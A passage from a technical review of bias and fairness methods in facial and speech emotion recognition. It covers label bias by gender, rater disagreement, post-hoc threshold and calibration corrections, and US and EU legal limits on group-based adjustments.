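Some of the difference between models comes from a choice that has nothing to do with groups. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient $g$. Adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam also divide by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. For RMSProp:

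$$v\leftarrow\beta v+(1-\beta)g^2 \qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

A parameter that matters mainly for young faces might have a steady gradient of 1, while one that matters mainly for old faces has a gradient of 0.05 because few of the images being averaged depend on it. SGD would move the first parameter 20 times as far as the second, while RMSProp would move both by about the same amount. A network trained with RMSProp should therefore learn features for the rare group sooner.

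*Some Optimizers are More Equal* (2025) analyses a simplified model of training and finds that RMSProp is more likely than SGD to settle on a fairer solution, particularly when the data are severely imbalanced. The Queen's University dissertation reports the same result for RMSProp and Adam, with supporting experiments on CelebA, FairFace and MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs. The two seem to describe the same research, so they are best counted as one piece of evidence.

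Tan and colleagues found no such consistent advantage. Across their seven datasets, the optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and the gaps, more than batch size or network depth did. But SGD worked better on CelebA, and Adam worked better on photographs of skin disease. These results suggest tuning the optimiser on validation data with group labels. Many fairness methods did not reliably beat a baseline tuned this way, which weakens any result that compares a fairness method with an untuned baseline.

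### Should the model know a person's age or gender?

The case for using group information is strongest when the same features mean different things in different groups. If wrinkles make a 75-year-old's neutral face resemble a 40-year-old's sad face, as Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest, a classifier that ignores age will misjudge one of them. But a network that sees the whole face can infer age without being given it, so the example is a stronger argument against hiding age than for supplying it.

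Giving the classifier a person's group also creates practical problems. A call centre would have to ask callers for their gender or estimate it, and people might reasonably refuse to tell an emotion detector their age or race. DeepFace estimates that many people in their seventies are middle-aged, so a classifier that relied on its estimates would apply the middle-aged adjustment to them. The law may restrict treating people differently by age or gender in some uses.

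Tan and colleagues' results don't favour either removing or using group information. An adversarial method improved results for both groups on three of the seven datasets, but on three others it helped the better-served group and hurt the other. Using a separate classifier for each group improved results for both on one dataset, but on two others it widened the gap and hurt the worse-served group.

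For most emotion classifiers, the better compromise is to use group labels only during training. Reweighting, gap penalties and a second prediction task all work this way, and none requires users to state their gender. The developer still has to collect labels for the training set, and the finished model's features may reveal gender to anyone who obtains them. *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition* (2019) treats this leakage as a harm in itself. It also considers whether someone could work out that a particular person's recordings were in the training data, which would be serious if the recordings came from therapy. If a service sends features to another company, hiding gender may be worth some loss of accuracy even if it doesn't reduce the error gaps.

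## Correcting biased emotion labels

Balancing every combination of gender and emotion in the training data does not correct labels that reflect different standards for women and men. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared underrepresentation with label bias on datasets such as credit records. Flipping some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative harmed fairness much more than removing members of that group did. Even with weak label errors, dropping the group from the training data was better than keeping it. Removing women is not an acceptable way to repair an emotion classifier, so researchers have tried to correct the labels or limit their influence on the network.

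### Same movements, different labels

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether raters judge the same expression differently on men's and women's faces. They call labels unbiased if gender makes no difference once the action units match. For happiness, which involves raised cheeks (action unit 6) and raised lip corners (12), this means:

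$$P(\text{happy}\mid \mathrm{AU6},\mathrm{AU12},\text{man}) = P(\text{happy}\mid \mathrm{AU6},\mathrm{AU12},\text{woman})$$

Without this matching, a dataset in which women smile more would look biased even if the raters were fair. Chen and Joo detected the action units with OpenFace, a face-analysis program, and used a classifier to estimate gender when a dataset had no gender labels. Anger involves four action units, including a lowered brow (action unit 4). Many of their 16 possible combinations are rare, so for anger Chen and Joo matched on one action unit at a time.

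| Dataset | Happy, men (%) | Happy, women (%) | Angry, men (%) | Angry, women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8 | 77.1 | 40.5 | 46.5 |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 100 | 93.3 |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1 | 87.0 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8 | 90.5 | 29.5 | 6.1 |
| AffectNet, labelled by hand (web) | 77.8 | 86.0 | 28.7 | 11.2 |
| AffectNet, labelled by a network (web) | 90.7 | 93.4 | 37.4 | 11.8 |

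The happy columns cover faces with both action units, and the angry columns cover faces with a lowered brow. The laboratory sets showed no significant gender differences. In the web photographs, among faces with the same movements, women received more happy labels and men more angry labels, although the ExpW difference for a lowered brow was not significant. The network in the last row, trained on AffectNet's hand labels, widened the anger difference from 17.5 to 25.6 points. Other emotions showed no clear gender bias, partly because fear and disgust are rare.

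OpenFace was equally accurate for men and women on cheeks and lip corners, but this does not quite establish Chen and Joo's claim that the remaining differences must come from the raters. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men smile in a set of web photographs, and raters label exactly the smiling faces as happy. A detector that finds 85% of smiles and wrongly reports one on 10% of the other faces is about 87% accurate for both genders. Among the faces where it reports a smile, 93% of the women and 85% of the men are actually smiling, so the happy labels would differ by 8 points even though the raters were fair. The difference would disappear in a laboratory set where both genders smiled equally often.

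This cannot be the whole explanation. By the same reasoning, women should be labeled happy more often than men among faces with neither movement, but in RAF-DB the shares were 19.7% for men and 19.2% for women. Chen and Joo also cite experiments in which observers saw women as happier than men whose smiles were equally intense. Rater bias is probably real, but its size is less certain than the table suggests, especially for anger, where faces matched on a single movement can still differ elsewhere.

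The supplement to their paper extends the test to age and race. It finds no consistent racial pattern and concludes that younger people are generally labelled happy more often. RAF-DB, the only web dataset with its own age labels, shows the opposite when split into four age bands: with both movements present, raters labelled 85.7% of people aged 20–39 as happy, compared with 90.3% of those aged 40–69. The supplement's two-band version reverses this, but its overall shares are arithmetically incompatible with the four-band ones.

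### Pulling matching faces together

Chen and Joo relabelled ExpW to test how its biased labels affect a model. Within each combination of action units, they changed randomly chosen men's labels to happy and women's to not happy until both genders had the same share of happy labels. They then tested classifiers on CFD photographs in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. A network trained on the original labels classified 39.2% of women and 33.4% of men as happy. After relabelling, the figures were 36.6% and 36.0%. The second network's training data were also balanced by gender and action units, so the new labels may not explain the whole reduction in the gap.

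Random relabelling adds errors, and Chen and Joo worry that training on altered labels could cause legal trouble. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, avoid altering labels by weighting examples so that training imitates training on the true labels, but their guarantee depends on assumptions about how the bias arose. Chen and Joo's alternative leaves the labels alone and adds a triplet loss. Each triplet has a face $x_i$, a second face $x_j$ with the same action units and a third face $x_k$ with different ones. With $f(x)$ as a face's embedding and $\alpha$ as a margin:

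$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trp}}=\sum_{i,j,k}\left[\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_k)\rVert^2+\alpha\right]_+$$

The brackets set negative values to zero. The total loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{trp}}$. Suppose a smiling man is at a squared distance of 0.9 from a smiling woman and 0.5 from an unsmiling man, with a margin of 0.2. The triplet adds $0.9 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$ to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trp}}$, and training moves the two smiling faces closer together. This makes it harder for the final layer to label one happy and the other not, even if the raters did.

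Chen and Joo compared this with four methods that remove or use gender information. The gap below is the difference between genders in how often the model outputs the emotion, averaged over five runs. In the test photographs, both genders show the emotion equally often.

| Method | Happy gap, ResNet-50 (points) | Happy gap, MobileNetV2 (points) | Angry gap, ResNet-50 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
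| Confusion loss | 4.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Adversary with gradient projection | 3.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Joint prediction of gender and emotion | 7.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Separate output layer per gender | 2.9 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Action-unit triplets | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The triplet loss did best in every column, but its average happiness gap of 0.6 points understates the gap in a typical run, because runs that favour men cancel out runs that favour women. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 points, so a typical run's gap was about 2 points. For anger, the triplet loss beat separate output layers by 0.3 points, against a standard deviation of 3.9. These tables give no accuracy figures, so emotion detection may have worsened as the gaps narrowed.

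### Errors in the action-unit detector

The triplet loss uses OpenFace's output as the ground truth for each face. Chen and Joo compared that output with expert coding of 24,600 photographs. For a lowered brow, the movement most closely tied to anger, OpenFace was 92.8% accurate on women and 85.4% on men. They equalised the two by levelling down, setting a separate threshold for each gender that lowered the accuracy for women to 85.5% and left the accuracy for men almost unchanged. They could not check OpenFace's accuracy on tightened eyelids and lips because the experts had not coded them.

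In *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions*, Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger (2020) also found bias by gender and skin colour in an action-unit classifier they trained, though they could not attribute its weaker results to those two attributes alone. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Generalizable and Fair Facial Action Unit Detection* (2024) tries to reduce such bias by using generated faces and aligning the groups' features during training.

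Age is the most worrying case. If a detector mistakes wrinkles on an older person's neutral face for a lowered brow, the triplet loss will pull that face towards younger people's frowns. The correction would then teach the network the error it is supposed to remove. Developers should check the detector against expert coding for every group the correction is meant to help.

### Separating men's and women's judgments

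Speech has no action units, so Chien and Lee used the raters' votes instead. In their 2023 study of IEMOCAP, two men and four women labeled 7,362 clips across five emotions. On 4,324 of these clips, at least one gender's vote differed from the final label. Neutral labels matched the men's vote 90% of the time and the women's 35%, while frustration labels matched the women's vote 76% of the time and the men's 29%. A model trained on the final labels therefore learns the men's standard for some emotions and the women's for others.

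Their first stage learns features that favour neither. It combines the emotion loss, an adversary that tries to recover the raters' gender and a penalty on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's features would have to move to match the other's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage 1}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversary}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}$$

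The second stage takes these features and learns the men's and women's votes separately, with a triplet loss that groups examples by the raters' gender. The user can choose the men's view, the women's view or the first stage's neutral output. The table gives each figure for an ordinary network and then for the relevant stage. The parity score covers only the clips where the votes differed, and a score of zero means the outputs favour neither gender's judgments.

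| Emotion | Stage 1: F1, final label (%) | Stage 1: parity score | Stage 2: F1, men's votes (%) | Stage 2: F1, women's votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77.7 → 68.8 | 0.65 → 0.35 | 67.7 → 80.8 | 62.2 → 86.8 |
| Happiness | 70.0 → 65.1 | 0.43 → 0.13 | 67.3 → 73.6 | 61.1 → 75.9 |
| Anger | 76.4 → 75.7 | 0.39 → 0.19 | 75.5 → 80.5 | 66.5 → 88.3 |
| Sadness | 82.3 → 76.8 | 0.17 → 0.09 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 75.9 → 81.0 |
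| Frustration | 63.5 → 70.2 | 0.63 → 0.45 | 62.2 → 85.2 | 65.0 → 77.4 |

The first stage roughly halved the parity score for most emotions, but F1 for neutral speech fell by nine points. Chien and Lee describe the losses as slight, citing drops of one to two points on clips where the men and women agreed. They do not list sadness, where F1 on those clips fell from 88.5% to 80.0%.

The second stage's gains are large, but only two men provided the labels that represent men's view. Largely the same people labelled the training and test clips, so the network may have learned their personal habits, and the results don't show that it would predict other men's judgments.

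Chien and Lee (2024) compared rater agreement in two datasets. For anger in IEMOCAP, male raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for all raters. In BIIC-Podcast, which had 30 male and 59 female raters, the figures were 0.19 and 0.22. They interpret this as a gender effect in IEMOCAP and individual differences in BIIC-Podcast, but two men who happened to hear anger alike would produce the same pattern in IEMOCAP.

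### Speakers and raters at once

An example shows how fairness between speakers can worsen fairness between raters, as the laboratory found. Suppose male raters hear anger in 20% of men's clips and 10% of women's, while female raters hear it in 15% of each. A model that flags 15% of both satisfies demographic parity between speakers. It matches the female raters' rates exactly but differs from the male raters' by five points for each gender of speaker. A model midway between the two groups of raters would flag 17.5% of men's clips and 12.5% of women's, leaving a five-point gap between speakers.

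The model could satisfy both requirements by flagging 10% of everyone, or 20%. Either choice is equally far from the two groups of raters, but further from the female raters than the compromise and no closer to the male ones. Chien and Lee's 2023 paper named joint speaker and rater bias as the next problem, and the laboratory proposed a two-sided model in 2024. Any model of this kind has to trade the two gaps against each other and against accuracy:

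$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}}+\lambda_s\,\Delta_{\text{speakers}}+\lambda_r\,\Delta_{\text{raters}}$$

The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_r$ depend on a judgment about whom the system should serve, so a developer cannot choose them by tuning for the best score.

### Training on every rater

Hosseini and colleagues recommend distributional labels for ambiguous faces, and *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) still lists ambiguous and noisy labels among the field's main problems. But a distribution does not record which rater chose which label. *EmoS* (2026), a benchmark of emotional video and speech, found that raters have recognisable styles. Some split remorse into sadness, disappointment and remorse, while others choose few labels. If one style is more common among the raters of one group, its effect on the labels will look like a difference between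 groups.

*The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Tavernor, El-Tawil and Mower Provost, 2024) gives each rater a separate output layer on top of shared speech and text features. For each clip, training updates only the layers of the people who rated it. The model then combines their predicted valence and arousal scores into a distribution. On MSP-Improv, an acted dialogue dataset with 1,434 raters in training, the distance from the true distribution was 0.503, compared with 0.515 for a network that learned the distribution directly. On MSP-Podcast, which neither model had seen, the distance was 0.507 for the rater-based model and 0.601 for the direct one, but the rater-based model predicted average valence less well.

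A model with a separate output layer for each rater has no layer for a new rater. In *More Similar than Dissimilar*, Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025) trained layers for the raters of MSP-Podcast, then matched each new person to the existing layer that best predicted a sample of their ratings. About 15 to 20 ratings were usually enough. On MuSE, a dataset of recordings of college students, this method's concordance with individual raters' arousal scores was 0.367, compared with 0.258 for a model trained on average ratings and 0.211 for randomly chosen layers.

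This makes it easy to add the judgments of people whom the original raters did not represent. But Tavernor and Mower Provost kept only raters with at least 30 clips, which cut the pool from 12,913 to 1,998. If a minority group's raters each labelled only a few clips, this rule would exclude them. Both studies measure agreement with raters, not gaps between groups of speakers, so they do not show whether their methods improve fairness.

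### What to output when raters disagree

Pooling all the votes gives more weight to whichever group has more raters. Suppose two men both hear anger in a clip, while one of four women hears anger and three hear frustration. The pooled share for anger is 3/6, or 0.50. Averaging within each gender first and then across genders gives (1.00 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63. The second method weights the groups equally, but each man counts twice as much as each woman, so one man's unusual rating can change the result a lot.

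The right figure depends on what the output is for. A tool that warns a writer how an email may sound should predict how its likely readers will take it, and could show two views if those readers differ. *EmoS* argues for training and testing on the broadest possible set of people, which makes sense for a general-purpose model with no particular audience. A broad average is a poor choice when some raters lack relevant knowledge. Dorn and colleagues had only raters who speak AAVE label the AAVE tweets, and counted an emotion as present if two of them saw it slightly or one saw it strongly. They call these labels "silver" because such a small group cannot speak for a community.

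Chien and Lee's switch between men's and women's views is transparent, but it leaves the choice of view to the user. A manager reviewing a complaint could pick whichever view makes the caller sound angrier. When a label will inform a decision about a person, serious disagreement between rater groups is a good reason for the system to withhold the label and send the clip to someone who can hear the context.

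### Judging a corrected model

A model that corrects for biased labels can score worse than a biased model on an ordinary test set, because the test labels contain the same bias. In the earlier example with reference labels, raters missed 60 angry people and wrongly marked 40 others as angry. Against the raters' labels, a model that detects every angry person and nobody else has an F1 of 0.74, while a model that reproduces the raters' labels has an F1 of 1. Against the reference labels, the two scores swap. A developer who picks the model with the higher score on the raters' labels will therefore discard the correct one.

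Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) showed this reversal with real data in *ABCFair*, though not about emotions. Their dataset pairs people's predictions of how 856 students would do at school with the students' actual results. They trained classifiers on the predictions and tested them against both. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the results. This is a direct test of the problem, but on only one small dataset.

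*How to be fair?* (2024) describes the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as false when both are measured on biased data. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta et al., 2019) proves that there are always ideal distributions on which a classifier can be optimal for both. The proof does not show that people's real emotions follow such a distribution.

Better labels may also help more than a better method. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) added bias to the training data but not the test data. Many fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. A plain logistic regression trained on clean data often did better than these methods, though reweighting still performed fairly well.

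Emotion labels for text can be checked against the writer's own account of what they felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses 1,001 descriptions of events that made their writers feel a particular emotion. Raters who saw the descriptions with the emotion word removed guessed wrongly for 27.8% of men's and 23.6% of women's. Using the majority of five guesses for each description gave error rates of 23.4% and 18.2%, a difference only just significant at the 5% level. The raters may not be responsible for the difference, because men may have given fewer clues in their descriptions. A corrected classifier could still improve on the raters' labels by matching the men's own accounts more often.

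When reference labels are expensive, a developer can collect them only for clips on which the corrected and uncorrected models differ. When the models agree on a clip, they are both right or both wrong, so the clip cannot affect which is more accurate. In the example, the models differ on 100 of the 2,000 clips. With a yes-or-no anger flag, exactly one model is right on each of these, so 100 reference labels are enough to show which is more accurate on the 2,000 clips. A split of 60 to 40 in favour of the corrected model would be borderline evidence that it is more accurate on clips in general. To estimate the remaining gap between women and men, the developer would still need reference labels for a random sample of each group.

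## Post-hoc correction of a trained model's outputs

Post-hoc correction adjusts a trained model's output scores or labels, often differently for each group, until a chosen gap between groups closes. Customers who buy a finished emotion classifier can use it even though they usually cannot rebalance the training data, change the loss or correct the training labels. It takes little compute and works with any model, but it mostly moves errors from some people to others because it adds no information about the person.

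### A separate threshold for each group

The call centre's anger detector found 60 of the 100 angry women and 160 of the 200 angry men. The simplest correction is to lower the score at which the detector flags women and leave the men's threshold unchanged. The new threshold might find 80 of the 100 angry women but raise false alerts among the 900 other women from 45 to 108.

| Measure for anger | Women, old threshold | Women, new threshold | Men |
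|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output rate | 0.105 | 0.188 | 0.24 |
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.872 | 0.88 |

The TPR gap is gone and the DP gap has shrunk from 0.135 to 0.052. But each additional angry woman detected comes with about three extra false alerts, and more than half of the flags on women are now wrong. That may be acceptable if a flag brings the caller a more experienced agent, but it is not if a flag marks her as abusive.

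The new threshold also doesn't change the ranking of the women's scores. If the detector scores a calm woman with a loud voice higher than a quietly furious one, any threshold that flags the furious woman will also flag the calm one.

The centre has to choose the threshold from labelled clips, so it will miss its target by some margin. With 100 angry women in that sample, a TPR of 0.80 has a standard error of 4 points. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in detecting fake speech, compares several practical ways of setting thresholds for women and men with an "oracle" that sets them from the test labels. Nobody could deploy the oracle, but thresholds cannot remove any gap that it leaves.

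### Matching both error rates

Lowering the women's threshold matched the TPRs and left the FPRs at 0.12 and 0.10. No other pair of fixed thresholds is likely to do better. Each group has its own curve, along which TPR and FPR rise together as the threshold falls. Hardt and colleagues point out that two thresholds can match both rates only where the curves cross. If the detector separates angry from calm men better than it does women at every threshold, the curves meet only where it flags nobody or everybody.

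Their solution is to make the better-served group's outputs partly random. For men, the centre sets two thresholds. It always flags scores above the upper one, never flags scores below the lower one, and flags scores in between at random with a set probability. With suitable settings, the men's rates become 0.80 and 0.12, the same as the women's. The detector still finds 160 angry men but now raises 96 false alerts on men instead of 80, with no benefit to women.

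The cost is higher if the vendor supplies only flags and no scores. The centre can then keep each flag with probability $a$ and add a flag to an unflagged clip with probability $b$, which gives:

$$\mathrm{TPR}' = a\,\mathrm{TPR} + b\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) \qquad \mathrm{FPR}' = a\,\mathrm{FPR} + b\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

The version with the fewest total errors keeps a random 76% of the men's flags and adds a flag to a random 2.8% of the unflagged women. Both groups end up with a TPR of 0.61 and an FPR of 0.076. The classifier finds 122 angry men instead of 160 and 61 angry women instead of 60, while false alerts on women rise from 45 to 69. This satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it closes the TPR gap almost entirely by finding fewer angry men.

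Hardt and colleagues regard the loss of performance as an incentive. Under equalised odds, the group that the model serves worst limits performance for everyone, so whoever bears the errors has a reason to improve the model for that group. If retraining made the women's ROC curve pass through a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, an ordinary threshold for each group would satisfy the criterion without randomisation. The argument works when one organisation both bears the errors and controls the model. A call centre using a vendor's detector, for example, bears the errors but can't retrain the model.

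### From one emotion to seven

Thresholds extend easily to classifiers that can output several emotions per clip, as in the speech benchmarks. Each emotion is then a separate yes-or-no decision with its own threshold for each group, which makes 14 thresholds for two genders and 42 for six racial groups.

A classifier that must choose one emotion needs offsets instead. For emotion $k$ and group $g$:

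$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \left(\log p_k + b_{k,g}\right)$$

Suppose a woman's clip has a probability of 0.45 for disgust and 0.35 for anger. Adding an offset of 0.3 to women's anger probabilities changes the output from disgust to anger. If raters labelled the clip as disgust, the correction has lowered women's TPR for disgust, so the developer has to set all seven offsets together. Standard software may not help much, as *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models* (2024) notes that Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, did not directly support more than two classes.

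Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness*, extend the randomised rule to more than two classes. For each group, they build a table of the probabilities of keeping each emotion the model outputs or changing it to another. With seven emotions, the table has 49 entries. A linear programme picks the entries that cause the fewest errors while keeping the groups' rates equal. The strictest version equalises the rate of every output for every true label, which requires 42 equalities between two groups, compared with two for a yes-or-no detector.

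The system must then draw each output at random from the table. Always taking the most probable entry can simply return the original predictions.

Putzel and Lee ran the method 936 times on synthetic data with three classes. When the programme minimised plain errors, 30% of the solutions stopped predicting at least one class. Weighting rare combinations of class and group more heavily cut that share to 0.2% but reduced accuracy somewhat. Putzel and Lee expect the problem to worsen with more classes. This matters for face data, where about 2% of images show disgust, because a classifier that never predicts disgust has a TPR of zero for every group and therefore shows no gap between them.

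The tables also need reliable error rates for every group. The usual RAF-DB test split contains five fearful and six disgusted African-American faces. Five or six faces are far too few to estimate the rates of seven possible outcomes, so a correction fitted to them would mostly reflect chance.

### Calibrating each group's scores

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the label occurs, so that raters labelled about 70% of the clips scoring 0.7 as angry. A detector can be calibrated overall and still be off within groups, for example if women's clips scoring 0.3 are angry 45% of the time. Per-group calibration fits a separate conversion from raw scores to probabilities for each group. For seven emotions with raw scores $z_k$, a common form is:

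$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T_g + b_{k,g}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T_g + b_{j,g}}}$$

The temperature $T_g$ makes the group's probabilities more or less extreme, and the offsets $b_{k,g}$ raise or lower the scores of particular emotions. Fitting only the temperature makes the probabilities better calibrated but never changes which emotion ranks first, so every TPR gap of a classifier that outputs a single emotion stays the same.

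Offsets change a model's outputs, but they do not necessarily make error rates more equal. Suppose calibrated anger scores take only two values, 0.60 and 0.05, and the centre flags the higher one. To match the label rates of 10% for women and 20% for men, 91 of the 1,000 women's clips and 273 of the men's must score 0.60. Although its scores are calibrated for both genders, the detector then finds 55% of angry women and 82% of angry men, with FPRs of 4% and 14%. Hardt and colleagues cite a general proof that calibration within each group does not imply equalised odds. Calibration also fits scores to the raters' labels, so it adds any bias in those labels that the raw scores lacked.

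A large test on other data shows the same thing. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 records to predict which students at an Ontario college would finish their programmes. They simulated a model that the college had bought and could not alter, then calibrated it separately for domestic and international students. The gap between the groups in the share predicted to succeed grew from 15.2 to 16.0 points. The FPR gap grew from 3.9 to 12.5 points, which the paper describes as a slight widening.

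### Deciding uncertain cases in one group's favour

Reject-option classification, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012, changes only uncertain outputs, those in a band around the decision boundary. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of fairness methods, defines it as giving unprivileged groups the favourable outcome and privileged groups the unfavourable one within that band. If the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a loan applicant from an unprivileged group who scores 0.45 gets the loan, and one from a privileged group who scores 0.55 does not.

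Emotions have no fixed favourable outcome. Favouring women in the band means flagging them for anger if the flag brings a caller faster help, and not flagging them if it summons a security guard. With seven emotions, the favourable outcome is harder to define, because nobody can say in general whether it is better to look sad or neutral. A developer could favour whichever emotion the model misses most in each group, but that amounts to a threshold adjustment.

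The band also needs to change when there are seven emotions. A probability near 0.5 indicates uncertainty between two classes, but with seven, the top emotion may have a probability of only 0.30 and the next 0.28. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 would miss this very uncertain prediction. The margin between the top two probabilities would be a better test of uncertainty.

### One test of all three stages on faces

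Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness for Facial Expression Recognition*, ran one of the few experiments on emotion data that compare bias corrections applied before, during and after training. They used the gender and race labels in RAF-DB, with the same numbers of images and the same type of network as Xu and colleagues. They used an image generator to make a counterfactual of every face by lightening the skin, but did not darken any because generators of the time did that badly.

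For the repair before training, they added the lightened copies to the training set. For the repair during training, they passed each face $x$ and its copy $x'$ through the same network. The loss combined the ordinary cross-entropy on both with a term that penalises the network when its prediction for the copy departs from $\hat{y}$, its prediction for the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.5\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x')\right] - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

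For the post-hoc repair, they applied reject-option classification to a network trained on originals and copies. A final version combined all three.

| Version | Counterfactual consistency | Group accuracy ratio | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Before training (augmentation) | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| During training | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
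| Post-hoc | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| All three together | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Every repair lowered the group accuracy ratio (lowest divided by highest) from the baseline's 0.97, although Cheong and colleagues write that the methods can improve it. Consistency, the share of faces whose label stayed the same when skin tone was changed, did rise. Of the three repairs used alone, the one applied during training had the highest consistency.

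Some of that rise probably has little to do with fairness. Two labels drawn independently in proportion to the emotions in the test set would agree about 24% of the time. The baseline's 30% is barely higher, so lightening the skin changed its predictions almost as much as using a different photograph would have. A real sensitivity to skin tone seems an unlikely explanation, because 77% of the faces were already white. Artefacts from the image generator are more likely, and Cheong and colleagues concede that the images are not completely satisfactory. Training on edited faces would teach any network to cope with such artefacts. The baseline is also uncertain, since its consistency is between 0.34 and 0.41 in a separate table by gender and race. The post-hoc repair's 0.42 is hardly an improvement on those figures.

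The reject-option rule has a more basic problem. As written, it reclassifies a face as $y$ if the probability $p(y \mid x)$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the person belongs to a minority group. The paper earlier defines $y$ as the correct emotion. On that reading, the rule needs the true label, which no deployed system has, and it can only raise accuracy because every face it reclassifies gets the correct label. If $y$ is instead the emotion that the model predicted, the rule replaces each prediction with itself.

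It is unclear from the results which rule the code applied. Accuracy on white faces was 0.61 with augmentation alone and 0.68 with the post-hoc version, although a rule that favours minorities should not affect them, the largest racial group. The two networks probably came from separate training runs, in which case the difference between them does not measure the effect of the post-hoc step. The combined model's accuracy of 0.78, nine points above any single repair, is hard to trust without knowing whether the post-hoc step used the test labels.

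The rule also defines the "minority" as the smaller group. The augmented network's accuracy was 0.65 for African-American faces, 0.67 for Asian faces and 0.61 for white faces, so a working version of the rule would have favoured groups for which the network was already more accurate.

The same problem later appeared outside emotion recognition. McConvey and colleagues tested six post-hoc methods, including a version of reject-option classification that also treated the smallest group as the deprived one. International students were the smaller group but already had the higher rate of predicted success, so the rule widened the gap from 16 points to about 21. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower rate, the gap narrowed to 8.6 points, but the model wrongly predicted success for 49.9% of the domestic students who went on to fail or leave, up from 43.8%.

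### Knowing the person's group

All these corrections require the person's group, or a guess at it, each time the system runs. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, measured how accurately general-purpose models infer such groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified gender from the voice for 99.6% of clips in one set of video recordings and 87.5% in a set of short recordings. It estimated the speaker's age to within five years for only 36.0% and 26.4% of clips, respectively.

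Guessed gender is good enough for some purposes. If the call centre misjudges 12.5% of women as men, and those women's anger scores are typical of women's, the old threshold is applied to them and the TPR for women is 0.775 instead of 0.80. Guessed age would be nearly useless for setting thresholds by age band.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) describes LinearPost, a method that handles many classes. It shifts each class's score according to the probabilities that a person belongs to each group, instead of relying on a single guess of their group. It guarantees fairness only if those probabilities are accurate on average across many subsets of people. A group predictor that works on young voices but fails on old ones would break the guarantee for older speakers, who are the most likely to need it.

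Any correction that depends on the group also works against counterfactual consistency. Under the call centre's new thresholds, a score that flags a woman may not flag a man, so converting her voice to a man's could change the output even if the detector gave both recordings the same score.

### Legal limits

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when hiring or promoting. An enthusiasm score from an automated video interview could well count as such a test, so an employer who lowered the threshold for women would be taking a legal risk even if the aim was to correct a measured error. The provision does not mention age, and it does not cover a call centre's customers, though other discrimination law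 may. It is less settled whether the provision applies to methods that use group labels only in training, which is another reason to prefer those methods for hiring.

European law regulates the sensitive data used to correct a model more than the correction itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The regulation added *Article 4a*, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other providers, and organisations that use AI systems, may do so when the bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination.

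An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data are inadequate. Nobody else may receive the sensitive data, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. Sensitive data include racial or ethnic origin and health but not gender or age, which fall under ordinary data-protection rules.

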